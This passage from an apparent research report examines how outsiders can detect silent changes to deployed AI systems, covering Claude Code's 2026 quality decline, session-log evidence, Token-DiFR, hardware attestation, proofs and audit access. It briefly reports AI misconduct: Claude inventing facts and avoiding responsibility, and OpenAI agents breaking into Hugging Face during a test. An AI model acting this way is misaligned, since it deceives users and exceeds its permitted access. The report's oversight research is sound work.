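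None of the three changes gave Claude Code a new ability, and Anthropic told users about one of them, the lower default effort, in a message inside the program. Not everyone saw the message or took it in. One user wrote on the forum Hacker News that he learned of the new default only after the quality of the output "nosedived", and that he lost perhaps a day's work.

The instruction of 16 April was less visible. It told the model to keep text between tool calls to 25 words and final answers to 100 words unless the task needed more. Anthropic's *Changelog* (2026) lists dozens of changes for that day, including a new menu sorting option and a new effect for one keyboard shortcut, but not this instruction.

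Anthropic's own tests had missed the problems too. It tested the instruction internally for several weeks and found nothing wrong, and the 3% drop appeared only when it ran a broader set of evaluations. InfoQ (2026) points out that staff were using different builds of the program than the public. The bug with old reasoning passed human and automated code reviews, and two unrelated experiments then made it hard to reproduce. Anthropic took more than a week to find the cause, and credited users who had sent feedback or posted reproducible examples.

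#### What the session logs contained

The most detailed outside evidence came from Stella Laurenzo, a senior director of AI at the chip company AMD. According to VibeCodeHQ's *An AMD Director Documented Claude Code's Quality Collapse*, she filed the analysis as an issue on Claude Code's GitHub page on 2 April, three weeks before Anthropic published its explanation. Her collaborator Ben Vanik, whose logs the analysis uses, asked Claude to write the text and posted it in full as *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows* (2026).

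Claude Code stores a log of every session on the user's computer. The analysis covers 6,852 of these logs from 30 January to 1 April, containing 234,760 tool calls. Its most useful measure is Claude's number of file reads per file edit, because a careful programmer reads the surrounding code before changing it.

| Period | Files read per edit | Edits to a file Claude had not recently read |
|---|---|---|
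| 30 January to 12 February | 6.6 | 6.2% |
| 13 February to 7 March | 2.8 | 24.2% |
| 8 to 23 March | 2.0 | 33.7% |

The analysis also estimates the length of Claude's reasoning from the signature that the logs contain for each block of reasoning. In 7,146 blocks with visible text, signature length closely matched reasoning length (a correlation of 0.971). By this estimate, the median length fell from about 2,200 characters in early February to about 720 in late February and 600 after 12 March.

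Another widely quoted figure is weaker evidence. Vanik wrote a script that stopped Claude from giving up early or avoiding responsibility, and TechRadar repeated the finding that such incidents rose from zero to about ten a day after early March. But Vanik added each phrase the script searched for after a particular incident, so the earlier count may be zero partly because nobody was yet looking for those phrases.

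The logs come from real work, which makes them relevant but hard to interpret. In March, Vanik began running five to ten or more sessions at once, up from one to three, across ten projects. Different tasks may need different amounts of reading. The weekly figures also varied before any suspected decline, from 21.8 files read per edit in the last days of January to 6.3 the following week. A controlled comparison would repeat the same tasks on the same code every week. The auditor could then shuffle the results between weeks, as in the permutation test, to see how often chance produces such a large fall.

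#### Where Laurenzo and Anthropic differ

The accounts agree that Claude Code got worse in March and that less reasoning was part of the problem, but they disagree about when the decline began. In Vanik's logs, files read per edit fell from 5.2 in the week of 9 February to 2.8 the following week. The first change on Anthropic's list came more than two weeks later. The logs also end on 1 April, so they cover only a few days of the bug with old reasoning and none of the period when the instruction to be brief was in force.

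Laurenzo's analysis also connects the decline with a change that hid Claude's reasoning from users, which Anthropic introduced in stages between 5 and 12 March. Boris Cherny, a member of the Claude Code team, replied that the change affected only the display. He wrote that the model reasoned as before, but its reasoning no longer appeared in the stored logs, which may have distorted Claude's analysis of them. This is a fair objection to part of the argument, but it doesn't explain the shorter reasoning in late February, when the logs still contained the full text.

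Cherny offered a different explanation for the February decline. Claude Code had begun using "adaptive thinking", in which the model decides how long to reason, when Claude Opus 4.6 launched on 9 February. He also mentioned the lower default effort, but dated it to 3 March, too late to explain the February decline. If adaptive thinking was responsible, the decline in the logs may partly reflect an openly announced new model rather than a hidden change to an old one.

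Anthropic did not include adaptive thinking among its three causes. But Cherny wrote in a reply to another user that the user's sessions had run at high effort all along, and that adaptive thinking seemed to have allotted too little reasoning to some turns. Claude had not reasoned at all in the turns where it invented facts. Anthropic's list may therefore be incomplete, though Anthropic meant it to explain the previous month's reports, not February's.

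The analysis also suggests that Anthropic was rationing reasoning when its servers were busy, because the estimated reasoning length varied more by time of day after 8 March. The evidence for this is poor, since the busiest working hours were not the worst and some of the hourly figures rest on very few samples. Anthropic wrote that it never intentionally degrades its models.

If Anthropic reported the number of reasoning tokens with each answer, as Laurenzo requests in the analysis, users could measure a reduction in reasoning directly, even with the reasoning text hidden.

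#### Finding new tools in the logs

Session logs can reveal new abilities that statistical tests miss, even with a thousand samples from an endpoint. The logs record each tool call by name, so a new tool's name appears the first time Claude uses it. ChatGPT's users have only the Activity panel, which they would have to save by hand.

Claude Code's changelog also covers tools better than instructions. In April 2026 Anthropic listed a new tool for sending notifications to a phone and announced that a tool for PowerShell, the Windows command shell, was "progressively rolling out". Users could switch the PowerShell tool on or off.

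An auditor can't tell from a log whether a new tool came from an update to the program or from a setting changed on Anthropic's servers. Claude Code downloads *feature flags*, settings that can turn parts of the program on or off without a new version. According to the later entries in Anthropic's *Changelog*, the company added an option on 6 November 2026 that stops these downloads and leaves every flag at its built-in default. An auditor can now run the same version of Claude Code with and without the downloads and compare the tools each copy offers.

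## Can anyone verify that the served system is the one that was evaluated?

An auditor who checks an endpoint every hour can detect that its model has changed since the checks began, but not whether the first model checked was the one in the system card. If the provider swapped the model before then, every later check would compare the substitute with itself and show no change. Chauvin and colleagues' border-input test has the same limit.

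To verify that the system answering users is the one the developer evaluated, an auditor needs a link between the two that outsiders can check. Abraham and Bucknall call this link a *chain of custody*, and none of the nine providers they scored offers a complete one. Some of the pieces already exist, and a few companies have used them.

### Names and hashes

All nine providers include a version or date in their model names. Five document snapshot names that customers can pin so that later requests go to the same version. Only two publish which snapshot each *alias* (a name the provider can point to a new version) currently refers to.

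A pinned model name is free to use and lets a researcher repeat a test months later, if the provider is honest and careful. The provider's own software writes the name in each reply, and it would write the same name even if someone had changed the weights, the system prompt or the filters behind it.

A hash is a better identifier because it is computed from the files themselves. The hosting service Replicate labels each deployed version with a hash and keeps old versions available. According to Abraham and Bucknall, an evaluator who records the hash during a test can later verify that the served version is bit-for-bit identical to the one tested.

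Someone who holds the model files can check them by recomputing the hash, but a customer who only sends requests has to trust that Replicate is running those files. A published hash would still expose accidental changes, and an employee or inspector could disprove a false one. Hashing a model takes little compute and doesn't reveal its weights, so OpenAI or Anthropic could print the hash in a system card.

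### Comparison with a trusted copy

In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) studied what outsiders can establish about a provider that may be trying to deceive them. They trained classifiers to tell a model's text from that of its quantized version, but the classifiers were right only about half the time, no better than chance. In earlier work, similar classifiers had told entirely different models apart with about 98% accuracy. Asking the models to identify themselves revealed at most the family and developer, and a system prompt could make a model identify itself as Llama.

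Model Equality Testing failed when the provider mixed answers from the original model and a quantized version. When a fifth of the answers came from the quantized version, the test reported a substitution no more often than it would have if there had been none. Log probabilities were more informative, but an auditor needs a copy of the model to compare them with, and the values varied somewhat between graphics chips and software versions.

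Token-DiFR, the main method in *DiFR*, makes better use of a trusted copy by removing most of the randomness. Many servers choose each token by adding a random number to every token's score and taking the highest total. The random numbers come from a *seed*, a starting value that makes the sequence repeatable. If the auditor knows the seed, an honest provider has almost no freedom in what it returns:

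1. The auditor sends a prompt and a seed, and receives an answer.
2. The auditor runs the prompt and the answer through a trusted copy of the model, which gives the scores at every position in a single pass.
3. The auditor recreates the random numbers from the seed and works out which token the copy would have chosen each time.
4. Where the provider's token differs, the auditor measures how far it fell behind, then averages these gaps over many tokens.

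The total for token *i* is *s*ᵢ + *T* × *g*ᵢ, where *s*ᵢ is the token's score, *g*ᵢ is its random number and *T* is the temperature. The gap is the highest total minus the total of the token the provider returned. Suppose the temperature is 1, token A has a score of 3.0 and a random number of 0.2, and token B has a score of 2.5 and a random number of 0.9. The totals are 3.2 and 3.4, so the copy chooses B. If the provider returned B, the gap is zero, and if it returned A, the gap is 0.2. One small gap may come from rounding, so the auditor compares the average gap with the gaps produced by machines that run the model correctly.

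In the experiments, more than 98% of an honest provider's tokens matched exactly. Token-DiFR detected weights stored at 4-bit precision almost perfectly from 300 tokens of output. Storing the model's working memory at lower precision is a subtler change, and detecting it usually took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens. When the researchers accepted several kinds of graphics chip as legitimate, the basic version of the test could not reliably detect an increase in sampling temperature from 1.0 to 1.1 in one of the three models.

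The provider does no extra computation, but it must accept a seed and disclose how it samples. Without a seed, an auditor can still check answers at temperature zero, but a dishonest provider could serve the evaluated system only at that setting.

A model with public weights can behave differently depending on which company serves it. *DiFR* cites a check by Moonshot AI, the developer of the Kimi K2 model, in which some hosts' tool calls were only 61% to 72% similar to those of a reference version. A host could therefore appear to serve the right model while its customers' agents used tools noticeably differently than they would with the reference version.

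Nobody outside OpenAI or Anthropic can run a test that requires the weights of their models, because the companies keep those weights secret. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) proposes a way for customers to check a model's computation without seeing its weights. The provider records evidence while the model runs, and the customer later picks parts of the computation to check. Protected hardware on the provider's side recomputes those parts and returns only the result of the check. The customer still has to trust the hardware.

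### Attestation and public release logs

A *trusted execution environment* is a protected area of a computer that even the operator should not be able to read or alter. The hardware can produce an *attestation*, a signed statement of which software it loaded. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes how this works for AI models. The main processor and the graphics chip each supply a signed report, and the graphics chip releases the keys for its encrypted connection only after the reports pass a check.

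Cai and colleagues consider this the most robust defence against a provider that substitutes models. The auditor has to trust the chip maker, whose keys sign the statements, instead of the provider's word.

The protection slows the model modestly. When Cai and colleagues ran an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on one NVIDIA chip, protection reduced its output speed by 15% with one request at a time and by less than 3% with 64 at once. The first word of an answer took 9% to 16% longer to arrive. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey, reports a slowdown of under 7% for a model of that size and almost none for one with 70 billion parameters.

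An attestation identifies software by its hash, so an outsider also needs to know what the hash stands for. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* describes a system that solves this with a public log. Apple uses the system for AI requests that are too demanding for a phone or laptop:

1. Apple enters the hash of every software release in a log from which nobody can remove an entry undetected.
2. Each server proves by attestation which release it is running.
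3. The user's device looks for that release in the log and encrypts the request so that only servers that pass can read it.
4. Researchers download the published software and compare it with the log.

If Apple changed the software on a server without logging it, users' devices would not send that server any data. Apple's *Security research on Private Cloud Compute* says researchers can start a release on their own Mac, run a demonstration model on it and modify the software. But a log entry doesn't explain what changed, and Apple may publish the software up to 90 days after logging it, so a new ability could be in use for three months before researchers could examine the code.

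#### Who signs the statements

In the original design, Apple both ran the servers and made the chips. Trail of Bits' *PCC* (2024), a review by a security firm, warned that attestation gives users only limited guarantees when Apple effectively owns the signing keys. *OpenPcc* (2026) makes the same objection.

In June 2026 Apple extended Private Cloud Compute to Google's data centres, using NVIDIA graphics chips and Intel processors. According to Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute*, attestation for any component that could leak user data now relies on at least two independent vendors, so one company's signature would no longer be enough to pass off a false machine as genuine. Apple was still phasing in some of the protections that summer, and the change does not help with requests sent to servers built on Apple's own chips.

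The published software is also hard to read. The blog post *private ai clouds are the future of inference* notes that neither Apple nor Meta has fully reproducible builds for its private cloud, so a reviewer can't compile the source code and get the same hash. Researchers can still reverse-engineer the compiled programs that Apple publishes, but this is much slower than reading source code.

#### Where attestation is in use

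When Google first released Private AI Compute, its private cloud, it reported that an external auditor had validated the design, and it promised more attestation later. NCC Group (2025) reviewed the source code of one of the system's servers and the cryptography of its transparency log. A review like this supports claims about the software as it was at the time, but later releases need to be reviewed again.

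Other companies sell attested service. Phala's *Confidential AI Models* advertises open-weight models that return a signed receipt with every response. Cohere added the technology to Model Vault, its service for businesses, in September 2026. *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference* (Kerner, 2026) reports that Cohere plans to publish the full serving software so that independent auditors can check it.

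The largest laboratories have made less progress. Some AI chips don't fully support the technology, so Anthropic has explored using a trusted environment for a small, secure program that loads and runs the model. OpenAI said in November 2026 that it was testing private inference (Miller, 2026, *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference*).

All of these companies present the technology mainly as a way to protect customers' data. It can also identify the served system, but only to the extent that the attestation covers the weights and settings as well as the program that loads them.

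#### How attestation can fail

*A Confidential Computing Transparency Framework for a Comprehensive Trust Chain* (2024) points out that attestation can confirm the intended software is running, but not that it is free of flaws or backdoors. In a recent case that may illustrate this, a security researcher planted fake secrets in prompts to AI providers and watched for anyone who tried to use them. The service OpenRouter then disconnected three providers. Miller writes that one of them was apparently Phala, which serves models only from protected hardware. The disconnection doesn't prove that anyone broke into the hardware, since a prompt can also leak before it gets there.

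Attackers can also steal the signing keys. Help Net Security's *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (2026) notes that a signature made with a key extracted from the authorised chip looks the same as one made by the chip itself. Researchers have demonstrated physical attacks on such chips, which were designed mainly to resist software attacks.

This weakness matters more for verification than for privacy. A bank that rents a protected server mostly fears hackers and curious staff, but an auditor who suspects an AI provider of serving the wrong model has to guard against the company that owns the building and can open the machines. Apple tries to address this by taking high-resolution images of the components before sealing each server and having an outside observer monitor further checks at the data centre.

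#### Connecting the log to the safety tests

Even a perfect log shows only which release is running. To connect that release to a system card, the developer could run the safety tests inside protected hardware as well. The hardware would sign a statement containing the hash of the weights, the name of the test and the score. An outsider could then check whether that hash matches the one the server attests to. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (2026) cites several similar research projects, including one on safety scores.

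More simply, a developer could print the hash of the tested weights in the card today. Readers would still have to trust the developer's account of the tests, but they could check that it was about the model being served.

### Proofs without trusted hardware

With a zero-knowledge proof, a provider can in principle prove mathematically that it ran a particular model without revealing the weights. Earlier systems for producing these proofs were far too slow. *DiFR* gives a figure of 2,646 seconds per token for a 7-billion-parameter model, so a 2,000-token answer would take about two months.

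*FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) reduces the work by checking random samples of the computation. The provider first publishes a commitment, a kind of sealed fingerprint, to its weights, hidden prompts, number formats and sampling rule. After each answer, the provider proves that randomly chosen parts of the computation agree with the commitment. If a share *σ* of the computation is wrong, the probability that *k* samples all miss it is (1 − *σ*)ᵏ.

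The proof needs many samples because a dishonest provider could discard failed proofs and try again. If half the computation is wrong, the probability that 105 samples all miss the errors is 2⁻¹⁰⁵. Even after 2⁶⁴ attempts, the chance that any false proof passed would be at most 2⁻⁴¹, about one in two trillion. Song draws three such sets, or 315 samples in all. Catching errors in as little as 10% of the computation, rather than 50%, requires 2,073 samples and increases the proof's overhead about 6.6 times.

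At the default threshold, a provider could get just under half of the computation for every answer wrong and still pass. Song argues this is acceptable because the usual ways of saving money, such as sending a request to a smaller model, make nearly all the computation wrong.

Generating a proof for Qwen3-0.6B, which has only 0.6 billion parameters, took 450 seconds on a graphics chip. An ordinary processor can check a proof in about a hundredth of a second. Song has run parts of the system on larger models, but a commercial assistant would need much more computing power.

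### Prompts, tools and containers

Most of these methods were designed to identify a model's weights. They cover tools and containers much less consistently, and the abilities that Willison found in ChatGPT came from its tools and container.

| Method | System prompt | Tools | Container |
|---|---|---|---|
| Snapshot name | No | No | No |
| Content hash | Only if it is among the hashed files | Only if their code is among the hashed files | Only its starting software, if hashed |
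| Token-DiFR | Only if the auditor knows the full text | Only their descriptions in the prompt | No |
| Attestation with a public log | Only if the hardware measures it or measured software checks it | Same | Only its starting software and limits |
| Song's proof | Yes | Their descriptions and the model's calls, but not whether the results are true | No |

Attestation can miss settings that the provider loads after startup. NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down* explains that the check typically happens once, at startup. If the software later fetches its system prompt or list of tools from a database, a provider could edit the database without changing the attested hash. To prevent this, the measured software would have to reject any settings that did not match a logged hash.

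Apple's servers run only code that Apple has signed, and nobody can add code while the servers are running. A container that gives an assistant a shell can't follow that rule, because its purpose is to run programs the model has just written and packages it has just installed.

The provider could instead attest to what limits those programs, including the container's starting software, the list of tools, and the proxy rules that determine what the container may reach. Adding a package installer would then change a logged hash the same day, even without a release note.

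OPAQUE, a company that sells protected computing, has announced TRACE, a standard format for such records developed with AMD, Intel and others (OPAQUE, 2026). Each record lists the software that ran, the policies that applied and the tools an AI agent used. TRACE will help outsiders only if the big providers adopt it and publish the records.

### Inspection by people with access

An inspector inside the company could check all of these parts with ordinary records. They would compare the hash of the tested weights with the hash of the weights on the production servers, read the history of the tool settings, and ask for the test results that cover each addition. Checking a modest random sample of the servers would reveal any change that was at all common.

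*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage et al., 2026) proposes outside audits based on secure access to companies' non-public information. Auditors would verify developers' safety and security claims and compare the developers' practices with recognised standards. The proposal has four levels of assurance, of which the lowest covers a system over a limited period and the highest involves continuous checks designed to work even if the company tries to deceive the auditors.

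The difference between the levels matters for an assistant that changes every week, because a one-off audit that found every tool in order could be out of date within days. For the audit to stay useful longer, its report would have to list the weights, tools and network permissions that each conclusion relied on, so that readers could tell which conclusions to recheck when any of them changed.

Government institutes have some access after release. In August 2024 the US AI Safety Institute, now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), announced agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that covered major new models before and after public release. OpenAI reported in *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI systems* (2025) that CAISI had tested ChatGPT agent after its launch and found two new security flaws, which OpenAI fixed within one business day.

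Testing a released product in this way can find flaws, but it doesn't necessarily show testers which weights and settings the servers load. The European Commission has the clearest legal power to go further, since it can demand access to a model.

Independent evaluators depend more on invitations. Much of their published work is done before a launch, such as SecureBio's tests of ChatGPT agent. Companies sometimes open their records after an incident. When OpenAI's agents broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face during a test in July 2026, the evaluator METR investigated the agents' behaviour, reasoning and communications. That inquiry covered an internal test, but it suggests that companies can give outsiders detailed records when they want to.

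### Terms of service and the safe harbour

Anyone without an invitation has to use the public service and accept its terms. Abraham and Bucknall found that six of the nine providers restrict benchmarking or have broader clauses that could deter it. Cohere, which has the highest percentage on their scorecard, has the most explicit clause, forbidding access for "any other benchmarking or competitive purposes". OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and xAI restrict using their services to develop competing products, and a cautious university lawyer might think this covers a published comparison. The host Together AI also prohibits benchmarking.

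Anthropic enforced a clause of this kind in July 2025, when it cut off OpenAI's access to Claude. Abraham and Bucknall cite press reports that benchmarking was among the concerns. The case is weaker evidence of a threat to auditors than it first appears, because OpenAI is a direct competitor and Anthropic told *Wired* that it would still allow OpenAI access for benchmarking and safety evaluations.

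Providers have understandable reasons for these clauses. A rival can copy some of a model's abilities by sending it large numbers of questions and training on the answers. An auditor's benchmark may look much the same in the provider's logs, and a test of whether the assistant will help with a weapon looks like an attempt to build one. A provider may also worry that a badly run comparison will mislead its customers. But a clause that covers everyone also stops people whose work poses none of these risks.

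*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre et al., 2024) proposes that AI companies promise not to take legal action against good-faith safety researchers or suspend their accounts. Legal protection alone isn't enough, because a researcher who loses account access still can't finish the study.

Abraham and Bucknall want regulators to establish the protection instead. It would cover benchmarking for governance, auditing or academic research. To qualify, researchers might have to publish their methods, have no commercial aim and notify the provider within a fixed period.

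Any notice the protection requires from researchers should come after the test, because a dishonest provider warned in advance could send their accounts to the genuine model. A ban on commercial aims would exclude professional audit firms, which would then need the provider's permission. The protection should also explicitly cover inventories of tools and containers, because a rule limited to "benchmarking" might leave out someone who asks an assistant to install a package and reads the logs.
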